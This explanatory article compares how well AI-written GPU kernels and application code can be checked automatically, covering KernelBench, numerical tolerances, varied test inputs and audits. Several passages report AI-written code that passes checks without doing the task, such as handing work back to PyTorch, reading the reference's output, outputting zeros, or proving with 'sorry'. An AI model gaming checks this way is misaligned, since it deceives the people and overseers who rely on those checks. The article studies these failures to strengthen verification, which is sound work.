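# Which AI-written code can be checked automatically: GPU kernels compared with application code

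## What a GPU kernel is and what it means to check one

A GPU kernel is a function that runs on a graphics processing unit, the chip that does most of the arithmetic in modern AI. It is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. For example, a kernel might multiply two matrices or rescale a row of numbers so that they add up to one. The simplest kernels take about ten lines of code, and a kernel's mathematical definition determines the correct output for any input.

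AI systems now write many of these kernels. They also write application code, the software that serves users or runs a business, such as a shop's checkout or a clinic's booking system. To decide whether to accept AI-written application code, a person usually reads it. With a kernel, they can instead run it beside a slow, trusted version, compare the outputs, and time both. How far running and comparing can replace reading matters to anyone who has more AI-written code than their reviewers can read.

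### Threads, blocks, shared memory and barriers

A program starts on the ordinary processor, which copies data to the GPU and launches the kernel there. *Programming Model*, a chapter of NVIDIA's manual for its CUDA platform, explains that a launch starts many threads at once, often millions, all running the same code. Each thread can look up its own number and use it to work out which piece of the data to handle.

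Threads are grouped into blocks, and all the threads in a block run on the same small processor inside the GPU, so they can exchange results quickly. Code in one block cannot assume that another block has already run or is running, because the GPU may run blocks in any order, at the same time or one after another. Within a block, the threads form groups of 32, called warps, which in NVIDIA's model execute instructions together.

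Shared memory is a small, fast memory on the chip that every thread in a block can read and write. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) gives its size as 48 to 256 kilobytes per block. The GPU's main memory holds gigabytes but is slower to reach. A typical kernel loads its data from main memory, works on it in shared memory, and writes the result back.

A barrier is a line of code at which every thread of a block stops until the others have arrived. CUDA's basic barrier is `__syncthreads()`. According to NVIDIA's *Writing SIMT Kernels*, the threads' earlier writes to shared memory are complete before any thread continues past the barrier. If the programmer leaves out a necessary barrier, one thread may read a memory location before another has written to it. This is a data race, in which two threads touch the same memory without synchronisation,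 at least one of them writes, and the result depends on timing. Unnecessary barriers don't change the answer, but they make the kernel slower.

### Softmax as an example

Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive numbers that add up to one. Language models use it in attention, the step that weighs how much each part of a text matters to the part at hand. For a row x₁ … xₙ the formula is

yᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(xₙ))

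so the row 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes roughly 0.03, 0.09, 0.24, 0.64. In PyTorch, a Python library in which researchers write AI models, one line is enough:

```python
y = torch.exp(x) / torch.exp(x).sum()
```

That line can serve as the reference, the slow and trusted implementation whose output defines the right answer. A first kernel for the same job is longer. The one below follows the naive version that Driscoll and colleagues use as their example, and runs as a single block with one thread for each number in the row.

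```cuda
__global__ void softmax_row(const float *in, float *out, int n) {
    extern __shared__ float e[];   // scratchpad, one slot per thread
    int t = threadIdx.x;           // this thread's number
    e[t] = expf(in[t]);            // write one exponential
    __syncthreads();               // wait for all the others
    float total = 0.0f;
    for (int j = 0; j < n; j++)
        total += e[j];             // add up the whole row
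    out[t] = e[t] / total;
}
```

For a row of four numbers, four threads each write one exponential into the scratchpad and wait for the others to finish. Each thread then adds up all four slots and divides its own exponential by the sum. This is wasteful because every thread computes the same sum.

Without the barrier, thread 0 may add slot 1 to the sum before thread 1 has written to it, which makes the sum wrong. But the broken kernel could still give the right answer on every run, because all four threads fit in one warp and threads in a warp tend to move in step. A row of 1,024 numbers spreads over 32 warps, so the error has more chances to appear. Driscoll and colleagues warn that some races appear only in extremely rare executions, and that others stay hidden as long as a particular GPU happens to keep the threads aligned.

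Fast kernels also differ in structure from their reference code. FlashAttention, a well-known attention kernel, relies on a softmax that processes the row while keeping a running maximum and a running sum, rescales the sum whenever the maximum changes, and needs no shared memory. This softmax is mathematically equivalent to the reference formula but rounds differently, so any comparison of outputs has to accept small discrepancies.

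### Why faster kernels save money

AI companies run the same few kernels over and over on very large numbers of chips. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, traced live model-serving traffic on Alibaba clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators and built a benchmark of 30 operations from it. Five of the 30 took about 64% of the set's total GPU time, and one attention operation took 36%. Halving that operation's running time would free about 18% of the total.

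Training offers smaller but similar savings. Google DeepMind's announcement *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the code-writing agent of that name made one matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster, which cut the training time of Gemini, Google's language model, by 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken around a twentieth of the training time. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) claims that the company's kernel-writing agent raised the throughput of one advertising model by more than 60% on NVIDIA GPUs, enough for five GPUs to do the work of eight. Both companies are reporting on their own systems, but the direction is plausible, and the figures explain the interest in faster kernels.

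The main reason to have an AI write kernels is the number needed. Engineers at Meta calculate that there are thousands of combinations of chip type, model design and operation, many of which need their own kernel. Tuning one kernel by hand can take an expert weeks.

### The loop of proposing, testing and timing

An AI system rarely gets a fast kernel right on the first try, so engineers put it in a loop. The system receives the reference and a description of the hardware, and proposes a kernel. A harness, an ordinary program with no AI in it, compiles the kernel, runs it and the reference on the same inputs, compares the outputs, and times both. The prompt for the next attempt includes the result, which may be a compiler error, a mismatch, a running time, or a profile of where the time went.

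Meta runs this as a search over a tree of hundreds of candidate kernels. The search picks promising candidates, has the language model vary them, and backtracks from dead ends. It stops when a kernel reaches the target speed, the budget runs out, or progress stalls. The survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026) suggests that many other systems refine kernels in the same iterative way.

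People still help write GPU kernels. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Baidu team's entry in a kernel-writing contest. The team used a harness that compiled, checked, timed and archived the kernels written by the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. On every operation the team evaluated, the kernels that agents wrote with experts suggesting directions beat the ones they wrote alone.

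### KernelBench

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) built *KernelBench*, the test bed that much of the later work uses or criticizes, because fast kernels can arrive years after the models and chips they are written for. FlashAttention appeared five years after the Transformer, the model design it speeds up, and adapting it to a new generation of NVIDIA chips took until two years after their release.

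KernelBench has 250 tasks, each a short PyTorch program. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as one matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a kernel can merge into one, and level 3 has 50 complete models. The AI must return a faster version of the program that gives the same outputs, and it may choose which parts to replace and what language to use. The harness tests the new version on five random inputs of fixed shape. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, a web introduction to the benchmark, gives evaluation speed as the reason for using only five.

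The main score, fast₁, is the share of tasks on which the kernel is both correct and faster than PyTorch. More generally, fastₚ is the share on which the kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch, so fast₀ counts every correct kernel regardless of speed.

With one attempt per task, the best models of early 2025 succeeded on fewer than 20% of the 250 tasks. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 49 (12%, 36% and 2% on the three levels) and OpenAI's o1 on 40 (10%, 24% and 12%). None of the other five models reached 8% overall. Many kernels failed to compile or crashed, and others ran but gave wrong numbers.

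Feedback helped a great deal. Ouyang and colleagues let R1 try each task ten times and varied what it saw between attempts:

| What DeepSeek-R1 saw | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 12% | 36% | 2% |
| Its previous kernel | 18% | 44% | 4% |
| Previous kernel, plus errors and test results | 41% | 62% | 12% |
| All of these, plus a timing profile | 43% | 72% | 18% |

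Most of the gain on level 1 came from feeding back errors and test results. Llama 3.1 70B, a weaker model, gained only a few points from the same feedback. After ten attempts, almost all the kernels that R1 still got wrong on the first two levels ran normally but produced wrong outputs. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that a failed comparison gives a model less information than a compiler error does.

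Those scores are out of date. Meta now claims a correct and faster kernel on all 250 tasks, but Diario TI's *La IA escribe kernels para GPU* reports that the best of seven models fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times on a stricter version of the benchmark. Production work is harder still. On the Alibaba operations, Yang and colleagues found that the best of six coding agents, working unaided, reached 10.7% of the speed that the hardware allows.

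Companies are using AI-written kernels. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had ported or written "almost 100% of the kernels" for running one of its models on AMD chips. Anthropic said this took about three days, when such work used to take six to twelve months. The claim covers only the processing of prompts, and Anthropic has not said how the speed compares with NVIDIA's chips. Anthropic also has reason to impress investors, since it is about to sell shares. But it said the work involved "basically no human intervention". If that is accurate, probably nobody read most of those kernels closely, and confidence in them has to rest on automatic checks.

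### What a person does by reading

Developers usually check changes to application code by line-by-line review. Suppose an AI system edits a web shop so that customers can cancel an order until it ships. Before the change goes live, a developer reads the added and deleted lines and considers whether "ships" means that the warehouse has printed the label or that the courier has collected the parcel, and what happens to an order when only half of it has left. The shop's tests run too, but the change goes in only if the developer approves it. This review relies on the developer having some idea of what the shop's owner wants. Because the behaviour is new, there is no slow, trusted version to compare it against.

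Developers can also check a kernel by reading it. Even when the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab imagined producing kernels at the push of a button, it had a researcher look through the finished kernel. Such a reader may not catch much, though. Driscoll and colleagues point to a widely cited GPU programming tutorial that relies on automatic synchronisation within a warp, which NVIDIA dropped after version 9.0 of CUDA. A programmer who learned from that tutorial could read a kernel with a missing barrier and not notice the error.

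If no one reads the code, catching errors depends entirely on the check. A search over hundreds of candidates keeps any kernel that passes and runs fast, including a wrong kernel that is fast because it is wrong. Yang and colleagues report that models could also pass by handing the work back to PyTorch instead of using the kernel language the task called for. One model, Qwen3.7-Max, achieved 84.8% correctness with only 43.8% adoption of that language. For production use, *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026), which describes a system for moving AI-written kernels into live model serving, adds requirements to a KernelBench-style comparison. These include an exact specification of the task, realistic workloads, a quick way to withdraw a kernel, and defences against passing the check without doing the task.

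Whether automatic checks can replace a person reading the code depends on what has to exist before a pass means the code is right, and on how often each kind of check has passed code that was wrong.

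## How to tell whether a task can be checked automatically

Some work takes far longer to do than to check. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking a finished grid takes a minute. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification in his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Other tasks take as long to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. Wei thinks the same is true of some data-processing programs, where following someone else's code takes as long as writing your own. Some tasks even take longer to check than to do. Anyone can invent a diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years.

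Wei's "verifier's law" states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He gives five conditions:

1. Agreed truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Fast checking: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Checking at scale: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. A graded score: the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

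A softmax kernel does well on all five conditions, because a formula defines the right answer and the running time gives a score. As evidence for the law, Wei points out that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of them. But he adds that a benchmark would have difficulty becoming popular if it didn't meet those conditions. This weakens the evidence, because there are few benchmarks that could show AI failing at tasks that are hard to check.

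Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly argued in *Verifiability* in late 2025 that AI automates what people can verify, whereas traditional software automates what they can specify. A task suits AI training if the system can start over, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each one. He counts code among the tasks where progress is fast. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) attributes the success of AI code generation to having a statistical model propose programs and a deterministic tool check them.

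These arguments are mostly about how AI systems learn. For someone deciding whether to accept a piece of code, agreed truth and low noise matter most. A model can learn a lot from a check that is wrong one time in twenty, but a company that relies on the same check will deploy the faulty code it misses.

The other three conditions can make a noisy check more dangerous, because they let a search try more candidates. Suppose a check has a 1% chance of wrongly passing each incorrect kernel, independently of the others. If a search produces 300 incorrect kernels, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

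### Questions to ask about code

"Low noise" is hard to judge directly, so it helps to ask more specific questions about the code.

Code is easiest to check when it replaces something that already works, because its output can be compared with the old version's. It also helps if the code has a small interface, meaning that it affects and depends on the rest of the system in few ways. A softmax kernel takes one array and returns another. The web shop's new option to cancel an order affects orders, payments, stock and emails, and a mistake could appear in any of them.

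The number of possible inputs also matters. A row of four 32-bit numbers can take 2¹²⁸ values, too many to test. One option is to test a sample and assume the rest behave the same way, and the other is to prove that the code is correct for every input. Sampling works fairly well for arithmetic that treats every number the same way, but badly for code with many special cases, because a random sample may not include a rare case such as a partially refunded order.

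Some qualities of code don't show in its output. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tested whether AI models could write classic algorithms along with machine-checked proofs that they were correct. Some models proved a simpler algorithm than the one requested, such as union-find (a method for tracking which items belong to the same group) without the shortcut that makes it fast. The simpler version still gives the right answers, so a proof about the answers alone won't reveal the substitution. Kernel harnesses avoid this problem by timing the code.

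The check also needs to work when the code's author is optimising to pass it. In AlgoVeri, models sometimes got past the verifier by assuming a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, or by writing `sorry`, which makes the Lean proof system accept a step without proof. A simple text search can catch `sorry`, but only if someone thinks to run it. The kernels in the Alibaba tests that handed their work back to PyTorch are a similar case.

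### Five tasks compared

The table applies these questions to five jobs a company might give an AI system. A database query is a request for data, such as a list of last month's customers, and the rewritten query should return the same rows faster. A port moves a program from one programming language to another. The new feature is the shop's option to cancel an order, and the redesign is a new checkout page. The answers are judgments about typical cases, not measurements.

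| Question | Softmax kernel | Query rewrite | Port | New feature | Interface redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do people agree on what is right? | Yes, within a tolerance | Yes, the same rows | Mostly, except about old bugs | Only after someone settles the details | Partly |
| Is there a reference? | Yes | Yes, the old query | Yes, the old program | No | Only for what should stay the same |
| Is the interface small? | Yes | The query is, but it reads a large database | Often not: files, networks, clocks | No | No |
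| Can a check sample the inputs or reason about them? | Yes, both | Yes, with varied test data | Partly | Only for cases someone thinks of | Hardly, since the inputs include people |
| Does every quality show in the output? | Nearly, if the check includes speed | Mostly | No, people must maintain the new code | No | No |
| Is checking fast, and can many checks run at once? | Yes | Usually | Often | The tests are, but human judgment isn't | No, if it needs real users |
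| Is there a graded score? | Speed | Speed | Tests passed, speed | Tests passed, a weak guide | Completed purchases, after a wait |
| Does the check hold against an optimising author? | If the harness is well guarded | If the test data is hard to predict | Less well outside the tested cases | Poorly | Poorly, since misleading pages can sell more |

The query rewrite looks almost as easy to check as the kernel, but the check depends heavily on the test data. If the test database is empty, the old and new queries both return nothing, and almost any rewrite passes. Missing values and duplicate rows cause subtler differences, so the test data has to include them. A port also has a reference, the original program, but that program may contain bugs, and someone has to decide whether the new one should copy them.

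The shop's owner can see at a glance whether she likes the redesigned checkout page, but she has to put it in front of customers and wait to learn whether more of them complete their purchases. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) classes properties that human judgment settles, such as whether an image looks good or a joke is funny, as easy to verify, and properties that depend on facts about the world as hard to verify.

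### Why the specification matters more than the language

These answers depend on how much of what people want from a program exists in a form that a machine can apply. The programming language matters little, since the one-line softmax reference is in Python and the web shop might be too.

Even for softmax, whether a reference is good enough depends on which inputs the specification covers. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(100) is too large to store, so the one-line reference returns an invalid result for any row that contains the number 100. Many real kernels avoid this by subtracting the row's largest value before taking exponentials, which leaves the mathematical answer unchanged. A harness that compared the two on such a row could reject the kernel because the reference's result is invalid. The one-line reference is good enough if the specification covers only numbers between −10 and 10, but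 not if it covers every row of finite numbers.

People can also make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Wei's example is coding problems, where reading a solution is tedious but a good set of tests can check any number of solutions quickly. The shop's manager could decide that an order counts as shipped when the courier scans the parcel, and a developer could turn that rule into tests. Part of the new feature would then have an agreed answer.

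But the tests are only as good as the decisions behind them. Keles argues that verification is a human activity as well as a mechanical one, and asks whether any two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system. Formal logic doesn't remove this difficulty. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) began their critique of program verification with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser: how does someone who replaces a vague intuition with a precise definition intend to show that the two are the same? No proof about the program can show this, because the intuition isn't part of the proof.

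AI systems also have difficulty writing specifications. *VeriContest* (2026) tested ten models on 1,006 competitive-programming problems, using a version of the Rust language that supports machine-checked proofs. The strongest model scored 97.51% on writing code from an English description, 57.16% on writing formal specifications, 13.82% on writing proofs and 6.76% on doing all three together. Competition problems come with unusually precise descriptions, so business software is probably harder to specify.

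### Seeing that a website works

Wei lists the code for a website like Instagram among tasks that are easy to verify. He writes that building such a site takes a team of engineers many years, but any layperson can quickly check whether it works properly. This is true of the parts a visitor can see, since anyone can upload a photo and notice if it doesn't appear.

An application can work and still be insecure. Suppose a web shop shows each order at an address that ends in the order number, and the code never checks who is asking. Customers can view their own orders as expected, but anyone who changes the number can read a stranger's order. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI-generated code security, reports missing authorisation of this kind in working applications, along with careless handling of passwords and requests that can reach files they shouldn't.

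*BaxBench* (2025) measures how often this happens. In each of its 392 tasks, an AI model writes the back end of an application, the part that runs on the company's server. The benchmark tests whether the back end works and then attacks it. According to *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), attacks succeeded on roughly half of the back ends that worked.

A later and much smaller set of runs had lower failure rates. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), attacks succeeded against 9 of 26, 7 of 23 and 6 of 24 working back ends in three setups. With a curated security prompt, the counts fell to 4 of 27, 2 of 22 and 3 of 18. The samples are small, but the drop suggests that some of the flaws came from unstated requirements. A back end that passes has resisted only the attacks included in the test.

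Scanning code for known insecure patterns takes less effort, but it can miss a lot. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) describes an earlier test on code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. A widely used scanner found the weakness being tested for in 18.46% of the samples, while people inspecting the code found it in 73.84%. An incomplete application might also pass security tests only because they never reach the flaw. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) therefore gave no credit in the 40 cases where an application passed the security tests but failed the functional ones.

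Trying out a site also reveals little about whether other people can maintain the code. Timbs, a software developer, compares two ways of fixing a bug. One engineer finds the cause and simplifies the program, while another adds a line that treats user number 543 as a special case. Both fixes can pass the tests, and the site looks the same to a visitor. But months later, a program full of such exceptions is harder to change.

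Wei's example therefore supports a narrower claim than his, that a layperson can check a site's visible behaviour in far less time than the site took to build. Somebody has to attack the site to find out whether it is secure, and read the code or work with it over time to find out whether it is maintainable. People may also be poor judges of what they haven't tested. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people using an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe that it was secure.

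### Is checking easier than writing?

The Instagram example is part of a wider argument about whether checking is generally easier than doing. The intuition that it is comes partly from problems like sudoku, which belong to a class that computer scientists call NP. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, so it is poor evidence about problems outside the class.

Outside NP, checking a solution can be harder than writing one. It is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends. But no program can decide, for every program it might receive, whether that program stops. Checking is harder here because the checker must handle every possible program, including those designed to defeat it, while the writer needs only one that works.

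The 2024 LessWrong post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues against the view, which it attributes to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that verifying solutions is generally easy. In a comment on the post, its author imagines a client who receives a large piece of C code from a contractor and wants to know whether it does what he wants and whether it has security holes. Formal tools are meant to answer both questions, but writing down what the client wants could take as much work as writing the code, and a security expert would distrust the tools' assumptions. Another commenter adds that people writing code can stick to what they understand, while people checking it have to handle whatever they are given.

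One reply is that a reviewer who finds a program too complicated to follow can send it back and ask for a simpler one, or for evidence that it is correct. For example, it is hard to tell whether a very large number is the product of exactly two primes, but easy if whoever supplied the number also supplies the primes. A commenter on the LessWrong post makes the same point about code review, but concedes that bugs still get past good reviewers.

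AI can also help with the checking. Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, says in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people struggle to find subtle bugs in a large body of code. If a second model points out a possible bug, they can judge much more easily whether it is real. Software has a further advantage because someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in.

Sceptics answer that confirming a flaw does not show that no others remain. A team can fix every bug that a model reports and still not know what the model missed. People know of few flaws too subtle for anyone to recognise, but this does little to show that such flaws are rare, since people would fail to notice them.

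Experiments don't settle whether verifying is generally easier than generating. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes one study of several benchmarks that found no gap between the two on a set of factual questions, and another in which models were better at generating answers than at verifying them. The comparison is of limited use in deciding whether to accept code, because checking a program for security holes may be easier than writing a secure program but still too hard to do reliably.

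It matters more whether the person who asked for the code can do without it. A company that wants a faster softmax kernel can reject every candidate its tools can't check. It gives up some speed but still has the slow version. A shop that needs a way to cancel orders can also insist on simpler code, but someone would still have to decide when an order counts as shipped.

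## Comparing a kernel's output with a reference

The usual way to check a kernel is to compare its outputs with those of a reference program. *RESOLVE* (2026), which describes a tool for testing and proving kernels, calls this the predominant method. Most harnesses, like KernelBench's, run both programs on random arrays of one fixed shape, compare the outputs number by number, and accept the kernel if every pair is close enough.

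Suppose the kernel's output is a and the reference's is b. The documentation for PyTorch's *torch.testing* counts them as close if

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol × |b|

The absolute tolerance, atol, is the same for every number, while the relative tolerance, rtol, allows larger errors on larger numbers. The allowed error is the sum of the two. With both set to 0.01, a kernel may be off by 1.01 when the right answer is 100. When the right answer is 0.001, it may be off by about 0.01, which is ten times the answer. PyTorch's `allclose` applies this rule to whole arrays.

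Mistakes in the harness can spoil the comparison. Many operations include random weights, and both programs need the same ones. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) report that they forgot to reset the random seed before building each program, which made three correct kernels appear to be off by 140%. They made ten measurement errors in all, and found four by running a hand-written kernel they knew was correct through the harness.

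A comparison can also pass a kernel that should fail. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes kernels that did nothing and still passed, because the harness read their output from memory that held the reference's answer. Even a sound comparison can't catch kernels that call PyTorch to do their computation, as some did in the Alibaba tests. *KernelAudit* (2026) argues that output checks alone leave such violations unresolved.

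### Why the outputs rarely match exactly

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. The 32-bit format, fp32, keeps about seven decimal digits. It can store 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not the number between them. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice, rounding each time, therefore gives 16,777,216, while adding the two ones together first gives 16,777,218.

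Fast kernels change the order of additions. The simple softmax kernel shown earlier adds up the row from left to right, whereas a fast one gives each thread part of the row and then combines the partial sums. Both are correct, but the last digits of their results can differ. A harness that required exact equality would reject most fast kernels that add up long rows.

The reference output also contains rounding errors, so a kernel that computes more accurately than the reference can look wrong. For example, according to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy*, PyTorch's convolutions (operations that slide a small grid of weights across an image) use TF32 by default, a faster format with fewer digits. Testers can avoid this problem by computing the reference in fp64, a 64-bit format that keeps about 16 digits.

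The tolerance has to depend on the number format. The table compares three formats, and its second column gives ε, the gap between 1 and the next larger number the format can represent. Fp16 and bf16 both use 16 bits, but bf16 covers a wider range of values with fewer significant digits.

| Format | ε | PyTorch's default rtol | KernelBench's atol and rtol |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0.00000012 | 0.0000013 | 0.0001 |
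| fp16 | 0.00098 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| bf16 | 0.0078 | 0.016 | 0.01 |

The KernelBench values come from code that Agarwal and colleagues quote. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) reports that the original version of the benchmark used 0.01 throughout. PyTorch's default rtol is tighter than KernelBench's for fp32 and fp16 but looser for bf16, and the origin of PyTorch's values is unclear. The developer drisspg (2025) tried to derive them from the error of a single rounding but could find no explanation other than "vibes". The fp32 value was about 22 times larger than the rounding error would justify.

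### A softmax kernel that returns only zeros

Softmax divides the exponential of each number in a row by the sum of the row's exponentials. For a row of 4,096 numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1, the exponentials lie between 1 and 2.72 and average about 1.72, so they add up to about 7,040. The outputs therefore lie between about 0.00014 and 0.00039.

Suppose a kernel skips the calculation, which makes it very fast, and fills its output with zeros. Its largest error is 0.00039. With atol and rtol at 0.01, the check allows an error of at least 0.01 on every number, so the kernel passes. Repeating the test with more random rows won't catch it, since their outputs are just as small.

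A tolerance of 0.0001 would reject the zeros on this row but not on a much longer one. KernelBench's softmax task has rows of 393,216 numbers, and Agarwal and colleagues found that its largest correct output was about 0.000004, so zeros pass at a tolerance of either 0.01 or 0.0001. They also passed on three more of the 60 tasks tested at 0.01, and on one of those three at 0.0001.

Two AI-written kernels in the same experiments passed because of this weakness. One applied softmax separately to chunks of 1,024 numbers, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. For two days, Agarwal and colleagues thought it was their best result. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and had a measured speedup of 283 times. They investigated it because no kernel could move the data that fast. Nobody had trained the model to raise its score on this check, so the kernels were probably ordinary mistakes that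 fell within the tolerance.

A tester can catch both by checking that each row adds up to one, but a kernel that writes 1/4,096 everywhere also passes this check. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also require the error relative to the size of the whole output to be less than 2%. The constant kernel's error would be about 27% on the example row.

The designers of a benchmark can also change the task. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, dropped 43 KernelBench tasks when re-evaluating the benchmark. METR's reasons included outputs below 0.01 and calculations that always gave the same constant. The lab repaired many such tasks, but it also enlarged arrays to make the timings more reliable. For softmax, a longer row makes the outputs even smaller.

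### Deriving a tolerance from rounding error

A tester can instead work out how much error a correct kernel should have. Rounding changes a result by at most a fraction ε/2 of its size. Adding N numbers takes N − 1 additions, so if every error had the same sign, the total error could reach about N × ε/2. In practice, some errors are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. The total error then tends to grow with the square root of N, like a person's distance from the start after N random steps forwards or backwards.

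Shah and Shrestha use the bound

tolerance = 4 × ε × √N × scale

where scale stands for the size of the numbers involved and the factor of 4 leaves a safety margin. For N = 4,096 in fp32, √N is 64, so the tolerance is 4 × 0.00000012 × 64, or about 0.00003 times the scale.

A test of the bound added errors of known size to the output of a correct operation. The correct version's own error was about 110 times smaller than the tolerance, and the smallest errors from a wrong kernel were about 76 times larger than the tolerance.

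In the softmax example, the largest output is a reasonable scale. The tolerance is then about 0.00000001, and the zero kernel's error exceeds it by a factor of more than 10,000. With a scale of 1, the tolerance for KernelBench's longer rows would be 0.0003, and zeros would pass again. For matrix multiplication, the scale has to reflect the size of the terms being added, or correct kernels will fail when positive and negative terms cancel. The total can then be near zero, while the rounding error depends on the much larger terms.

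The bound is a statistical estimate, so a correct kernel could exceed it. With 4,096 numbers, the worst possible rounding error is about eight times the bound. The bound is also of little use for sums kept in fp16, where it comes to 0.25 times the scale. An fp16 total that counts up in ones gets stuck at 2,048, because the format can't store 2,049. Good kernels therefore read fp16 data but keep the running total in fp32.

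### Bugs that ordinary inputs miss

A tight tolerance doesn't help if the inputs never trigger the bug. Many kernels process data in blocks whose length is a power of two. A row of three numbers leaves one slot empty in a block of four, and a softmax kernel should fill that slot with −∞, whose exponential is 0. If it uses 0 instead, the slot adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum of exponentials. For the row 1, 2, 3, the last output becomes 0.644 instead of 0.665, an error that even a tolerance of 0.01 catches. A row of 256 numbers leaves no empty slot, so the faulty kernel gives the correct output.

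This is one of the bugs that Sarkar planted for *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026). The study used 24 kernels, 15 of them correct and 9 with planted bugs modelled on documented AI mistakes. The other bugs included a missing square root and a matrix multiplication that overwrote its running total instead of adding to it. The test harness varied the shapes, including awkward lengths such as 1, 3 and 7, and compared each output with an fp64 reference. It ran 30 tests for each kernel in fp32 and another 30 in fp16.

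The harness caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. Sarkar then added one more faulty kernel and one more correct one, and the harness gave the same verdicts on five types of GPU. But one person chose both the bugs and the test, so the result doesn't show how often AI systems make such mistakes or whether the harness would catch others.

The comparison with the usual check is also less clear than it looks. Sarkar lists all nine faulty kernels as passing a fixed-shape check. A follow-up paper, *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026), reports that five of the nine bugs showed up under every choice of inputs, including ordinary shapes, so a fixed-shape check with a sensible tolerance should catch those five. Only the other four therefore support the case for varied shapes, and two of them are softmax kernels with the empty-slot bug.

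The follow-up compared several ways of choosing inputs, with eight runs per kernel:

| Inputs | Runs on faulty kernels that failed | Runs on correct kernels that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lengths (128, 256, 512) | 64% | 0% |
| Mixed lengths | 71% | 0% |
| Awkward lengths (1, 3, 7) | 78% | 0% |
| Mixed lengths, with some NaN and infinity | 94% | 73% |
| Mixed lengths, with extreme values | 99% | 94% |

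The ordinary lengths never revealed the empty-slot bug. Awkward lengths found it often but were worse than mixed lengths at finding a faulty attention kernel, so a tester needs both. Most of the false alarms in the last two rows came from a fault in the checker, which rejected any output containing NaN ("not a number"), even when the reference also gave NaN.

Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, also tried setting the tolerance from measured errors. The method takes the largest error in each run of a correct kernel, finds the level that 95% of these errors stay below, and multiplies it by 1.5. For softmax in fp16, this gave a tolerance 874 times tighter than the hand-picked one. Detection rose from 73.2% to 82.4% across 2,467 runs of faulty kernels, but 20 of 1,882 runs of correct kernels now failed. A tester also needs a correct kernel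 to measure before using this method, but can apply the derived bound to a new operation without one.

An input array's values, like its shape, can hide a bug. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes a kernel that should add up a column of numbers but stops one step early and adds only half of them. The program then applies GELU, a function that turns clearly negative numbers into almost zero. On KernelBench's random inputs, both the full sum and the half sum are clearly negative, so both end up close to zero. In a simulation of 400,000 outputs, the largest difference between the correct and incorrect results was 0.0005, well within the tolerance of 0.01. KernelBench's newer fp32 tolerance might have caught the bug, but inputs that made the sums positive would have exposed it easily.

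Biberstein and colleagues checked 6,988 kernels written by an AI system from the company Sakana AI, all of which had passed KernelBench's comparison, and found that 600 (8.6%) were wrong. The tool they used considers all possible inputs for one output number at a time, a method closer to proof than to testing. It treats arithmetic as exact, so the count leaves out rounding problems. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, report that KernelBench's tests also reject some correct kernels. They call testing "hopelessly inadequate" for this job and argue that AI-written kernels should come with proofs.

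### An audit of 2,638 accepted kernels

Shah and Shrestha tested AI-written kernels against a wider set of requirements, taken from *Kernel Contracts* (2026). Their verifier has twelve checks, which they call gates. Before using it, they confirmed that it rejected 19 deliberately broken kernels and accepted a correct one.

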